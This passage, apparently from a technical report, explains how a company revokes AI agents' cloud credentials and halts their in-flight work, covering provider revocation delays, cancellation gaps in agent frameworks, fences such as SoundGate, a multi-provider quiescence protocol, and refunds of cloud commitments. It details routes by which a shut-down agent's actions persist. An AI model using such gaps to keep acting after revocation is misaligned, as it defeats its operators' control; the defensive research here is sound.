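The company can reduce this exposure with shorter-lived tokens or a lower rate limit. A five-minute token would allow at most 3,000 calls, and so would a 15-minute token with a limit of 200 calls a minute. A rate limit offers little protection if one call can do serious damage, such as deleting a database.

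### Ending sessions at AWS

AWS role sessions last an hour by default, and customers can extend them to 12 hours, according to AWS. Some other temporary credentials last up to 36 hours. Policy changes may take a few minutes to take effect.

If several agents share an AWS role, the button for ending sessions stops them all. The agents that were not the target can open new sessions, but AWS's command-line tool may keep using the old credentials until someone clears its cache.

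To stop only A, the company can write a policy that denies A's source identity, a label the company can require when a session starts. Nobody can change the label afterwards, and it carries over if A uses one role to take on another. The session's name is less reliable because it can change with each new role.

Three kinds of access can survive a session revocation at AWS:

- **Sessions under another role.** If A used its role to take on a second one, the policy on the original role doesn't end the second session. The company has to deny A there too.
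- **Long-lived keys.** The policy works by checking when a temporary credential began. Requests signed with a long-lived key carry no such time, so the company has to disable those keys separately.
- **Access granted by the resource itself.** Some resources, such as file stores, have their own policy on who may use them. If the company only deletes a permission from A's role, A may still get in through the resource's policy. AWS tells customers to add an explicit denial there.

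Outside vendors can get temporary access to a customer's AWS account, and their sessions expire after an approved period. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* says that either the person who requested the access or an administrator can end it sooner.

### Ending sessions at Google Cloud

Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* warns that an agent may still be able to use a role after the company revokes it. A policy change typically takes two minutes to spread, but may take seven or longer. A change to a group's membership typically takes several minutes but may take hours, and removing a member is generally slower than adding one. The company can therefore organise its agents into groups for convenience, but in an emergency it should edit the policy itself.

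Google's Privileged Access Manager, which gives out temporary permissions on request, makes revocation convenient by treating each approved request as a separate grant. According to Google Cloud's *Revoke grants in Privileged Access Manager*, an administrator can end one grant or all active grants of the same type. The resulting record, which the company can copy into its ledger, shows who ended the grant, why, and when access began and ended. The company should allow for the usual delay before assuming that every service has stopped accepting the permission. A program that requests a revocation may at first get only a notice that the revocation is in progress, and has to check again later.

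For agents that act on behalf of users, Google Cloud's *gcloud agent-identity auth-providers revoke-authorization* describes a command that withdraws one user's authorisation. The command takes the user and the authorisation provider as arguments, but not the agent, so if two agents rely on the same user's authorisation, the company should check whether the command would stop both.

### Ending sessions at Microsoft Entra

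When an administrator revokes a user's sessions in Entra, this cancels only the refresh tokens, which apps use to get new access tokens. Any access token an app already holds keeps working until it expires, which can take up to 90 minutes. Microsoft says its service for software teams, Azure DevOps, may similarly take up to an hour to respond to a deleted account if no further measures are in place.

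Microsoft built Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) to close this gap. When an administrator disables an account, changes a password or revokes a user's sessions, Entra notifies participating services, which then reject the user's tokens even if they haven't expired. Microsoft aims for this to happen in near real time but warns that it may take up to 15 minutes.

The Insinuator team requested tokens for hundreds of Microsoft services and looked for a marker of CAE support. Of the 740 services whose tokens the team could read, 33 had it. Neither Azure Resource Manager, which customers use to create and delete machines, nor Azure's storage service showed any sign of support. An agent whose sessions the company had revoked might therefore still be able to start machines until its token expired. The company should also remove the agent's roles on the Azure resources themselves. Removing a role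 isn't among the events that Microsoft lists for CAE, so the company should test how soon the removal takes effect.

The team also timed revocations in the four services that Microsoft names as supporting CAE. SharePoint and Teams mostly blocked access within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph ranged from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. These times are rough because the team measured each combination of service and event only three times.

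A more basic weakness is that the app requesting a token chooses whether CAE can revoke it. Unless a refresh token works only on its original device, someone who steals it can request an ordinary access token, which CAE can't revoke. Even Microsoft's own apps often request ordinary tokens from services that support CAE.

Ordinary tokens can stop working before they expire, though. In earlier tests summarised by Insinuator, Fabian Bader found that Microsoft Graph also rejected some of them after an administrator disabled or deleted the account. He measured each case only once, but disabling the account as well as revoking its sessions may end access sooner.

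The table converts the documented delays into calls for an agent that makes 10 a second.

| What the company changes | Documented delay | Calls in that time |
|---|---|---|
| AWS: a policy | A few minutes | 1,800 in three minutes |
| Google Cloud: a policy | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or longer | 1,200 to 4,200, possibly more |
| Google Cloud: a group's membership | Typically several minutes, possibly hours | 36,000 per hour |
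| Entra: a user's sessions, with CAE | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 9,000 |
| Entra: a user's sessions, without CAE | Up to 90 minutes | Up to 54,000 |
| Entra: a group's membership or a sign-in rule | Up to a day | Up to 864,000 |

For urgent changes to a group or sign-in rule, Microsoft tells administrators to revoke the user's sessions as well.

### Sending a revocation to other organisations

A company with agents at ten providers may have to follow ten such procedures. It would be easier to send one message that every provider acted on, and the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for identity standards, has published specifications for this. The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) sets out how one organisation sends security events to another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages about sessions, such as a notice that a user's session has ended. Microsoft based CAE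 on CAEP.

Suppose the company's identity service sent such a notice about A to provider 1. If provider 1 accepted these notices and recognised A's identifier, it could end A's sessions without anyone logging in to provider 1. The company would still have to send provider 2 a separate notice about D, because provider 2 can't see that D is linked to A.

The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final versions of both specifications in September 2025. Eight implementations exchanged messages at a public test the following month, according to the foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025). They included products from Google, IBM and Okta, but none from AWS or Microsoft. In *Why CAEP matters now* (2025), Tulshibagwale also names Apple as an adopter. He co-wrote CAEP and works for SGNL, which sells products based on it.

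Even if a company has passed a test or appears on a list, some of its products may not end an agent's session on request. Microsoft, for instance, doesn't offer a public way for other companies to connect their services to CAE. The rules for making different products work together are also unfinished. In September 2026, the working group decided to revise its CAEP Interoperability Profile and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

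The Global Token Revocation draft proposes a more direct command that an identity service or security tool would send to another organisation's authorisation server to revoke all of a user's tokens. The server would have to cancel the refresh tokens and make the user log in again before issuing new ones. Cancelling access tokens is recommended but not required, because it may be impossible if they are self-contained.

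A "success" reply means only that the server has started the revocation. A server that supports SSF can send a CAEP message when it finishes, but doesn't have to. Parecki warns that an attacker could use the command to log people out everywhere, so the credential that authorises it should not permit any other action.

The command is too broad for many agents. If D works under an employee's account, revoking all the employee's tokens would also log out the employee and every other agent that uses the account. The record for Parecki's draft also shows that it is one person's submission to the IETF, has no formal standing, and expired in August 2026.

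Some pairs of companies have made simpler arrangements. *Securing non-human identities* (Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley) describes one between GitHub and Cloudflare. Cloudflare gives its new tokens a recognisable prefix and a checksum, a few extra characters that help to tell real tokens from random text. GitHub scans code for these tokens. If it finds one in a public repository, it notifies Cloudflare, which revokes the token and emails its owner. If the repository is private, GitHub notifies the owner, who has to revoke the token. The two companies don't have to agree on who an agent is, but the arrangement only catches tokens that someone has leaked in a form GitHub can recognise.

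### Expiry or notification

Short-lived tokens let the company end an agent's access without getting a revocation message to every provider. The agent has to keep renewing its token, and if the company refuses, access ends when the current token expires. This works even when the network fails or someone forgets a provider, but not if a program renews the token automatically without checking whether the grant is still valid.

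Expiry can also interrupt legitimate work. An agent with 15-minute tokens needs 11 renewals to finish a three-hour job. If the service that issues them goes down and stays down until the current token expires, the agent has to stop, perhaps halfway through a task. Microsoft tried shorter tokens and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

A notification can end one agent's session without affecting the others, but only if it arrives and the receiving service acts on it. Otherwise, the agent keeps its access, perhaps without anyone noticing.

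Microsoft lets continuous access evaluation (CAE) tokens last up to 28 hours because it relies on notifications to revoke access before they expire. Ordinary tokens last one hour by default. Microsoft argues that the longer lifetime makes apps more stable without weakening security. Insinuator disputes the security claim because CAE doesn't cover every relevant event and revocation isn't always immediate.

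A rough calculation shows how reliable notification has to be. Suppose the company wants to end a token that an agent has just received. An ordinary token would last another 60 minutes. A 28-hour token ends after five minutes if notification works, but lasts 1,680 minutes if it doesn't. If notification fails in a share $m$ of cases, the average time until the long token stops working is

$$5(1-m) + 1{,}680m \text{ minutes}$$

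This exceeds 60 minutes when $m$ is above about 3.3 per cent, so if harm grows in proportion to time, the long token is safer only if notification fails in fewer than about one case in 30. Only 7 of the 33 services that support CAE issued the longer tokens in the test, and an administrator can shorten these to 60–90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

The company can both send a notification to end access quickly and keep tokens short-lived in case the notification gets lost. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's proposal published by Cloudflare, recommends credentials that expire no later than the agent's task. Each renewal checks the task's original limits and any restrictions added since. It can't extend the task's maximum duration or restore a permission that the system has removed.

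Silverlock also proposes a way to make notification fail safe. When an agent asks for sensitive data, the system first tells every checkpoint to restrict what the agent can do next, and it releases the data only after all of them confirm. A lost message therefore can't leave the agent with the data but without the restrictions, though one broken checkpoint can stop the whole task. Silverlock gives no measurements of this method, which works only if the agent can't bypass the checkpoints. Outside providers would also have to support these confirmations, and the company can't force them to.

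### The Salesloft Drift case

A large theft in 2025 shows why it matters who can revoke a credential. Salesloft, a sales software company, runs a chatbot called Drift. Customers had connected Drift to their accounts at other providers, such as Salesforce, which stores customer records. Drift therefore held working credentials for many organisations at many providers, as a company's AI agents might.

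According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder later entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services. From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, says more than 700 organisations were affected.

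On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens at Salesforce (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google, 2025). This was the easy part for customers, who only had to reconnect the app if they wanted to keep using it.

But the intruder also had tokens for other services, and on 9 August had used some to read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August, then revoked the tokens involved and disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift. The revocation at Salesforce eight days earlier had no effect on tokens at Google. Salesloft had initially indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but Larsen and colleagues now advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

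By the time Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, it had replaced the client keys it managed centrally for OAuth connections, which invalidated all affected tokens at once. It couldn't do the same for customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys. Those customers had to look up their connections in Drift's settings and revoke each key at its provider.

Some customers had more to do. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, learned of the problem on 23 August. It disconnected the app and invalidated Drift's tokens, then began checking which of its own suppliers used Drift, because a supplier could have exposed Workday's data even after Workday cut its own connection.

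Salesforce also disabled the connection to Salesloft's main product, although Salesloft reported no sign of malicious activity there. The precaution was understandable while investigators were still working out how far the intruder had got, but it stopped records from moving between the two systems. Salesloft's staff had to help customers reconcile their data before switching the connection back on.

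Revoking Drift's tokens did not invalidate the credentials in the stolen Salesforce data, which included AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. The intruder had searched specifically for these credentials. Each customer had to search its own records for exposed credentials and replace them at the services that accepted them.

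## Stop work that is already under way

The company has now withdrawn A's credentials at provider 1 and D's at provider 2, and both providers refuse new requests that use them. Work that either agent started earlier may continue, because a provider may check a credential only when it accepts a job.

### Work that no longer needs the credential

Imagine A did five things at provider 1 on its last evening. It queued a request for two more machines. It scheduled a job that copies a database every night at 2 a.m. It asked a data service to call a web address when an export was ready, and a program at that address publishes the file. It started a program on one of its rented machines. Finally, it placed an order that provider 1 accepted but hasn't yet filled.

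All five can go ahead without A. The queue, the scheduler and the publishing program may run under their own credentials. The program on the rented machine may keep running after A's process exits. Provider 1 approved the order when it accepted the order.

In their preprint on revocation, Zhu and Wang call anything that can preserve or exercise authority in this way a "carrier". How hard a task is to stop depends on how far it has got. The company can often discard a task that A has only proposed. An accepted task may already have entries in a queue, and a running one may have passed credentials to helpers. A task that is nearly done may finish before the cancellation arrives.

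Lu points out that the saved instructions, shared memory and changed settings an agent leaves behind can affect other agents after its run has ended. If A left other agents an instruction to restart the export whenever it fails, B might do so under its own valid authority.

### What a cancellation request promises

The company can ask the provider to cancel the work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, has an extension for long jobs, described in *Tasks*. It lets a server answer a tool call with a task handle instead of a result. The agent can then check on the task with `tasks/get`, supply more input with `tasks/update`, or ask for it to stop with `tasks/cancel`. The Agentic AI Foundation lists video conversion and database migration as jobs long enough to need the extension.

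The server acknowledges a cancellation with an empty result, which doesn't show whether the work has stopped. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, servers should honour the request when possible, but cancellation is cooperative and the task may still end in another state, such as completed. The agent must therefore keep checking until the task reaches a final state. Even a "cancelled" status applies only to the task on that server, which may have passed part of the work to another service.

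The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, clients should expect no more updates after cancelling a task, if the agent supports cancellation. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes the operation as cancelling a task in progress and returning the task's record. A lack of updates afterwards is weak evidence that the agent has stopped, because an agent that keeps working without reporting looks the same from outside.

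The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is meant for "potentially opaque" systems, which can work together without access to each other's internals, so the company may learn that an agent at provider 2 has closed a task for D, but not whether a program the agent launched is still running.

Cooperative cancellation is reasonable in both protocols because a server can't be relied on to recall an email it has just sent. Zhu and Wang consider this kind of cancellation necessary for remote work. But the acknowledgement doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

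### How six agent frameworks handle cancellation

Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build and run agents, have the same problem. They usually let a program cancel a run or set a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether actions still took place after a framework reported that a run was over.

The tests used small workflows without a language model, so the results depended only on the framework. Each tool wrote a line to a log when a real tool would send an email or take a payment. Khan defined a failure beforehand as a log entry that appeared after the caller had learned of the cancellation or timeout. Each result was the same in at least three separate environments.

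Whether a framework can stop a running tool depends largely on how the tool runs. In Python, asynchronous code regularly returns control, which gives the framework a chance to interrupt it. An ordinary function may instead run on a separate worker thread, which keeps going when the framework cancels the run.

| Framework | Cancellation, tool on a worker thread | Cancellation, asynchronous tool | Timeout |
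|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Action takes place | Stops | Action takes place |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Action takes place | No result | Stops |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Action takes place | Stops | Action takes place |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Action takes place | Stops | Stops asynchronous tools; refuses a time limit on other tools |
| CrewAI | Action takes place | No result | Action takes place before the error appears |
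| LangGraph.js | Not applicable | Action takes place | Action takes place |

LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program.

Two Python tools that do the same job can respond differently to the same cancellation because their developers wrote them differently, and the person who cancels a run usually can't see which kind is running. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous code kept running, because JavaScript can't interrupt it the way Python can.

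CrewAI's timeout could be especially misleading. If a tool takes 30 seconds and the limit is 10, the caller waits the full 30 seconds and then gets a timeout error, even though the action took place. A program that retries after the error may make the same purchase twice. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoids this false assurance by not allowing a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt.

Khan ranks late actions as less serious than failures of human approval, because each such failure involves only one action that was already under way. Even one action can still be serious, though, if it is a nonrefundable purchase.

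Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long workflows that must survive crashes. Temporal passes a cancellation to a running activity only if the activity sends regular progress signals, called heartbeats. An activity that sent heartbeats stopped without acting, but the same activity without heartbeats acted after the caller had seen the cancellation. Actions also took place after a timeout. Temporal documents this behaviour. A company that moves its agents to Temporal for reliability still has to add heartbeats to its tools.

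Khan searched the six frameworks' public issue trackers for real cases. In one report, part of a LangGraph workflow kept running after cancellation. In another, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out, even though LlamaIndex passed the timeout test. These two reports show that the problem occurs outside testing, but not how often.

### A gate that refuses late actions

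Khan proposes to leave the stray threads running but block the actions they attempt, such as sending an email. A separate program called SoundGate receives a request before each action, with identifiers for the run and the action. The tool acts only if SoundGate releases the request. Once someone cancels the run, SoundGate refuses all its later requests.

This is an example of a fence, which blocks actions that rely on revoked authority at the point where they would take effect. Unlike a cancellation request, a fence works without the agent's cooperation.

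In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked the late action after cancellation in all six frameworks, in all five repetitions of each test. It also blocked late actions after timeouts in Microsoft's framework and CrewAI. Cancellations stayed in force after a crash and restart because SoundGate can save them to disk before confirming them. If SoundGate is down, the tools have to refuse to act.

Connecting a Python tool to SoundGate takes 22 lines of code and adds little delay. In 20 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a set of tests for agents, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes and took a median of 1.1 milliseconds for each. Finding every tool that needs the code is harder, and a forgotten tool can still act after cancellation. Khan therefore used the operating system to block all network connections except those to SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error, which somebody is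 likely to notice. Files and shared memory need separate restrictions.

One researcher ran these tests on his own prototype, mostly with scripted workflows. SoundGate also can't recall a request it has already released, such as a payment that a bank is processing. Its cancellation covers only one run, so if A has passed work to a remote agent that has its own run, the company has to stop that work separately.

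### Stopping one authority at several providers

In their preprint on revocation, Zhu and Wang extend the idea of a fence to several providers. Their protocol establishes "root-scoped quiescence", meaning that one withdrawn authority, the root, can no longer cause any new protected action. The protocol has five steps for A.

1. **Retire the authority.** The ledger marks A's grant as retired and refuses new delegations or credentials under it. The same entry fixes the list of providers to check and of messages already sent under A's authority.
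2. **Fence each provider.** Every provider on the list starts refusing actions that rely on A's authority.
3. **Account for pending work.** Each provider reports what happened to every job that depended on A.
4. **Account for messages between providers.** Every message on the list needs a final outcome.
5. **Move shared work.** C can continue a job if B's authority is enough for it, but has to switch to that authority explicitly.

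The company can't retire the authority and fence the providers at the same instant. Suppose it retires A's grant at 12:00, provider 1 installs its fence at 12:01, and provider 2 installs its fence at 12:03. If provider 2 accepts an action at 12:02, the action goes through, and provider 2 has to list it with a receipt. At 12:04, provider 2 refuses the same request. Each provider uses the order of its own log to determine what came before its fence, so the providers' clocks don't have to agree.

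The evidence needed in the third step depends on the kind of work. Zhu and Wang set out requirements like these.

| Pending work | Evidence that it is under control | What leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| MCP task | Its final state, a record of everything it started, and a fence where its actions take effect | An acknowledged cancellation alone |
| A2A task | Its final state or a refusal by a fence, and a record of work passed to other agents | No list of child tasks |
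| Credential | Confirmation from the issuer, a limit on how long other services may accept it, and the same for credentials derived from it | An unknown derived credential or an expiry that nobody enforces |
| Queue or scheduled job | A fence on new entries, a log without gaps, and an outcome for each accepted message | A forgotten scheduler that keeps adding jobs |
| Reserved operation | Proof that it finished or had no effect, and a fence on its completion | An unclear result |

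Reports from individual providers aren't enough to show that all work has stopped, even if every report is accurate. Provider 1 might send a message to provider 2 and then correctly report that it has no work left. Provider 2 might correctly report the same just before the message arrives, and the message could then start a new job.

Zhu and Wang therefore give each message a unique identifier and require exactly one final outcome for it. The receiving provider accepts it into a job on its list, a fence refuses it, or it expires under an enforced deadline. The identifiers have to match:

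$$\text{messages sent} = \text{messages on the fixed list} = \text{messages with a final outcome}$$

Comparing totals would miss errors. If provider 1 sent messages 1 and 2, and provider 2 reported outcomes for messages 2 and 3, both totals would be two. But the outcome of message 1 would be missing, and nobody would know where message 3 came from.

The new decision on C's job under B's authority and the switch from A's authority to B's must happen in a single step. Otherwise, C could claim B's authority while still using A's.

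### Stopped, not stopped or undetermined

The protocol has three possible verdicts, which Zhu and Wang call "quiescent", "not quiescent" and "indeterminate".

- **Stopped:** Every provider has installed its fence and accounted for its work, and every message has a final outcome.
- **Not stopped:** There is firm evidence that something can still act, such as a job that is open or a message on its way.
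- **Cannot be determined:** Nobody has found such a job, but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

A known problem takes priority over missing evidence. If provider 1 reports a live job and provider 2 doesn't answer, the verdict is "not stopped". Waiting doesn't improve a verdict, because after a week without an answer from provider 2, the company knows no more than it did on the first day.

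If the verdict is that a job is still running, the company has to end it or move it to another authority. If the verdict is undetermined, the company has to get more evidence from the provider or isolate the job from anything important.

A "stopped" verdict applies only to A's authority. C may still be working for B, and the verdict doesn't undo actions that a provider accepted before its fence. A's task may also be incomplete, so the company may have to finish copying a database under a new grant.

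### What the 17 tests found

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 17 cases, and all 17 ended as they had specified in advance.

| Result | Cases | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 | Two ordinary shutdowns with a fence, one restart, one process with outdated data, one move to another authority, and one case with two actions accepted before the fence |
| Not stopped | 3 | A retired authority without a fence, an open job, and a message on its way |
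| Cannot be determined | 2 | An opaque provider and a missing fence |
| Late action accepted after cancellation alone | 2 | A comparison without the protocol |
| Invalid or repeated records handled correctly | 4 | For example, a message that nobody had registered |

The most useful comparison isolates the effect of the fence. A worker process acknowledged a request to cancel a scheduled action, then attempted the action anyway. The action went through in both cases with cancellation alone, and in the one case where the system had retired the authority but not installed a fence. When the system had done both, it refused the action in both cases. Retiring the authority prevented new grants, but only the fence stopped work that was already scheduled.

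The refusal also held after a restart, and when a second process had loaded its data before the shutdown. That process had to read the current records before acting instead of using its old copy.

The worker was a real process on a local computer, but its "actions" were harmless entries in a file, and labels such as MCP and A2A stood for types of service rather than actual services. A second program accepted all 17 results and rejected 44 altered records. It shares no code with the first, but the same team wrote both and chose the expected answers. The tests therefore show that the prototype follows its own rules in these cases, but not whether AWS or Google Cloud could supply the evidence or how long a real shutdown would take.

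The team's proof covers more cases than the tests, but it depends on complete mediation and a complete list of providers. If A had opened an account that the company didn't know about, the protocol could return "stopped" while a job in that account was still running.

### Disable dependent jobs first

Stopping an agent can also start new work. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when an agent's regular signal stops. Such a program may be a sensible precaution, for instance to launch a replacement if the agent crashes, but it responds the same way to a deliberate shutdown.

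A job at provider 1 might start replacement machines if A, which normally sends a signal every minute, sends none for five minutes. If the company stopped A at noon, the machines would start shortly after 12:05 and, at $200 an hour, cost about $4,800 by noon the next day. Disabling A's credentials would not prevent this because the job starts the machines under its own role.

The company should therefore disable the job before it stops A. If the job protects a service that must stay up, Lu recommends having a trusted replacement take over before A stops. The replacement can then send the signal while the company shuts A down.

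Revoking a credential can also set off the job if A needs that credential to send its signal. The company should deal with such jobs before it denies A's existing sessions, and do the same with schedulers and programs that restart failed processes. If it empties a queue but leaves the scheduler running, the queue fills up again.

Working in this order takes time, which is a problem if A is doing damage. A fence that still lets the signal through can help, because the company can block A's purchases and data access at once, then disable the job, and only then end A's process. If the company can't block the harmful actions without also blocking the signal, it has to compare the harm A could do in the next few minutes with the harm the job might cause. Starting a few unwanted machines is usually better than letting A send out another thousand customer records.

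The company can't do any of this if it doesn't know the job exists. It needs a record of the tasks A has started, delegated or scheduled, kept where A can't change it. Lu wants an independent program to check after the shutdown for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. In an emergency, this check should come after the agent has stopped, so that it doesn't delay the shutdown.

### What an opaque provider makes impossible to establish

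Some providers can neither list all their pending work nor install a fence. Zhu and Wang prove that no test can reliably establish whether work at such a provider has stopped.

The argument uses two possible situations at provider 2. In the first, nothing remains of D's work. In the second, one delayed callback can still use A's authority to change a protected database. In both, provider 2 has acknowledged the cancellation and sends no further updates. Since the company sees the same evidence, any test must give the same answer in both situations. A test that answers "stopped" is wrong in the second situation, while one that never answers "stopped" fails to recognise that the work has ended in the first. Making the test random doesn't help, because the chance of each answer would still be the same in both situations.

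The missing information is inside provider 2, so more staff or a better language model wouldn't solve this. Waiting helps only if provider 2 enforces a time limit on the job and on anything the job has started. An end date in a contract isn't enough if old jobs keep running after it.

If the callback has to reach a database that the company controls, the company can still put a fence there to refuse the change. That fence can't stop actions that happen entirely inside provider 2, such as publishing a file already stored there or starting another machine.

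These limits are easier to deal with before an agent delegates any work. The company can ask each provider whether it can list pending jobs, refuse late actions and enforce a maximum running time. If provider 2 can do none of these, the company can limit D to small jobs whose late completion would do little harm, and keep anything irreversible at a provider that can refuse late actions.

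## Undo spending and resource commitments

The company has stopped all of A's work that it could reach, and now wants to recover what it can of the $4,000 it gave A with a single ledger entry. How much it gets back depends on provider 1's terms, how quickly the company acts, and what A has already done.

### Why reversing is harder than granting

On-demand machines are the easiest case because the hourly charge ends when the company stops them, though the provider doesn't refund earlier hours. Stopping a machine doesn't delete its disk, and cloud providers usually keep charging for the disk space until someone deletes it. If A left ten stopped machines with 500 gigabytes each, at ten cents per gigabyte a month, the company would pay $500 a month. Deleting the disks ends the charge but destroys any results stored only there, so the company should copy what it needs first.

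Releasing a GPU machine takes seconds, but another customer may take it immediately, and continuing to pay doesn't always secure a replacement. A Google Cloud commitment fixes a price but doesn't reserve capacity, so the customer needs a separate reservation for that. Microsoft says that Azure reservations give priority but don't guarantee a machine. Capacity may also cost more the second time. AWS, for example, says the price of a Capacity Block depends on supply and demand at the time of purchase. If another agent will soon need A's machines, the company should hand them over instead of releasing them.

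Prepaid processor time also can't be saved for later. Google Cloud gives the example of a customer who commits to 10 virtual processors, runs 20 for the first half of a month, and then runs none. The average is 10, but the commitment covers only 10 at any moment, so the customer pays on-demand rates for 3,650 processor-hours in the first half and wastes 3,650 committed processor-hours in the second. Stopping an agent halfway through a month wastes committed time in the same way if no other agent takes over its processors.

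Actions on data are harder to undo. If a backup ran at 2 a.m. and A deleted the database at 5 p.m., the restored version lacks 15 hours of changes. Restoring a backup doesn't undo a disclosure. The company can replace an exposed password, which makes the old one useless, but it can't replace its customers' names and addresses. Even inside the company, a cached result can survive after an agent loses access to the source, as Zhou and Zhang point out, so somebody has to find and delete A's copies separately.

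### When the revocation was the mistake

Revoking the wrong agent's permissions causes the same kind of loss. Suppose a false alert leads the company to suspend C for ten minutes. C was 20 hours into training a model on eight GPUs at $3 an hour each, and had not saved its progress. The company can restore C's permission from its ledger, but the job has to start again, and the company loses 20 hours of training that cost $480. If C had saved its progress every hour, the company would have lost at most $24 of computing.

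Even if C's progress was saved, it may have lost its place in a queue, or its machines may have gone to another customer while it was suspended. The company can limit these losses by blocking C's access immediately but keeping C's machines and disks for a day or two, until somebody has confirmed the alert. Keeping eight GPUs idle for a day would cost $576 at the same price, so for an ordinary job it may be cheaper to save the disks and release the machines.

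AWS made the opposite choice for shared Capacity Blocks. When the owner stops sharing a block, the other accounts can't start new machines in it, but running machines continue until 30 minutes before the block ends, according to AWS's *Share Capacity Blocks*. Withdrawing access by mistake therefore doesn't interrupt running work, but someone has to shut down a misbehaving agent's machines separately to stop it before then.

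### What the providers' terms allow

The largest sums are usually in long-term commitments. AWS Savings Plans, Google's committed-use discounts and Azure reservations offer lower prices to customers who agree to pay for a certain amount of use, typically for one or three years. As of October 2026, the terms for leaving early differ widely.

| Commitment | Cancellation or refund | What else the customer can do |
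|---|---|---|
| AWS Savings Plans | Full refund of upfront charges within seven days and the same calendar month, for plans of $100 an hour or less | Buy a more suitable plan after the return |
| AWS Capacity Blocks | None | Share most blocks within the same AWS organisation |
| AWS future-dated capacity reservations | Possible, sometimes for a charge | See the charge before accepting it |
| Google resource-based commitments | None, though Google may correct a mistake reported within 14 days | Share the discount across projects on one billing account |
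| Google spend-based commitments | None, though customers can ask support about accidental purchases | Use it in any project on the billing account |
| Azure reservations | Refunds for up to $50,000 of cancelled commitments in 12 months | Exchange for another reservation, or trade in for a savings plan |

The return window for a Savings Plan can be much shorter than seven days. AWS's *Returning a purchased Savings Plan* says the window closes when the calendar month ends in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). If an agent bought a plan at noon UTC on 30 October, the company would have 36 hours to return it. A company that missed the window over a long weekend could be held to the full commitment, which is about $2.6 million for a three-year plan at $100 an hour.

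AWS also limits the number of returns. The China edition of its *Quotas and restrictions* lists a limit of ten per calendar year for each management account, the account in charge of a group of AWS accounts. The FinOps Foundation's guide to the policy gives the same limit. If an agent bought eleven one-year plans at $100 an hour each, the company could return only ten and would owe $876,000 for the eleventh.

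AWS says customers can't move or split a Capacity Block, but they can now share one with other teams. AWS's *Amazon EC2 capacity blocks for ML can be shared across multiple accounts* (2026) announced in February that sharing was available at no extra charge. The owner still pays the upfront cost, and the other accounts pay only for their operating systems. Sharing isn't available to new AWS accounts or for UltraServers, AWS's groups of closely connected machines. Accounts use the block on a first-come, first-served basis, and the owner can't change machines that another account has started. If A's machines ran in a separate account and filled the block, B would have to wait until someone with access to A's account shut them down.

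Since June, AWS customers have been able to cancel future-dated capacity reservations, which secure machines up to 120 days ahead, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Future-dated Capacity Reservations Now Supports Cancellation* (2026). If a charge applies, the customer must accept a quote before the cancellation takes effect. If the reservation still has committed time left, the customer must first stop any machines running in it, so an emergency script that tries to cancel first would fail. AWS says this requirement prevents customers from being charged for cancellation and on-demand use at the same time.

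Google's commitments are harder to leave. Resource-based commitments cover specific hardware in one region. A customer who makes a mistake with one can ask Google Cloud for help within 14 days of the start date, but Google decides whether to approve the request. Customers can't change the project, region or type of commitment. But for most billing accounts, the discount automatically covers suitable machines in other projects, so B might be able to use what A bought without any transfer.

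Some changes to a Google Cloud commitment can also extend it. Google Cloud's *Merge and split commitments* explains that a merged commitment takes the latest end date of its parts. In Google's example, a customer who merges a commitment ending in January with one ending in December must pay for both until December. An agent could therefore add eleven months of charges without buying anything new. Customers can't fix this by splitting off the GPUs, because Google doesn't allow splits of commitments that include them. The company should also check for automatic renewal, which can extend a mistaken one-year commitment to two years.

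Microsoft is the most flexible, refunding reservations as long as the cancelled commitments within one billing scope total no more than $50,000 in any 12 months. If an agent bought two reservations with $40,000 left on each, the company could get a full refund on only one of them in that period. Red Hat, SUSE and prepurchase plans aren't eligible, according to Microsoft's *Self-service exchanges and refunds for Azure Reservations*. Cancellation is currently free. Microsoft announces a future fee of 12 per cent on its product page, but says in its documentation only that it might charge a fee and has no date for it.

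Exchanges don't count towards the $50,000, but each one starts a full new term, according to Licensing School, a guide to Microsoft's licences. In its documentation for Azure in China, Microsoft says new limits on exchanging compute and database reservations will start on 1 February 2027. In one of its examples, a customer who buys ten units before that date and exchanges two afterwards can then exchange each of the other eight only once.

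Companies will still be able to trade in a reservation for a savings plan. The new plan must be worth at least as much as the remaining commitment, according to Microsoft's *Self-service trade-in for savings plans*. A company that has made 18 of 36 monthly payments of $100 must commit to at least $1,800 more, so the trade-in changes what it is buying but doesn't reduce what it owes.

### How much of A's $4,000 comes back

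Provider 1's terms for A's GPU-hours resemble those for a Capacity Block, with no refund but some chance of reuse.

| Part of the grant | Amount | What the company can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Free money | $1,000 | All of it, at once |
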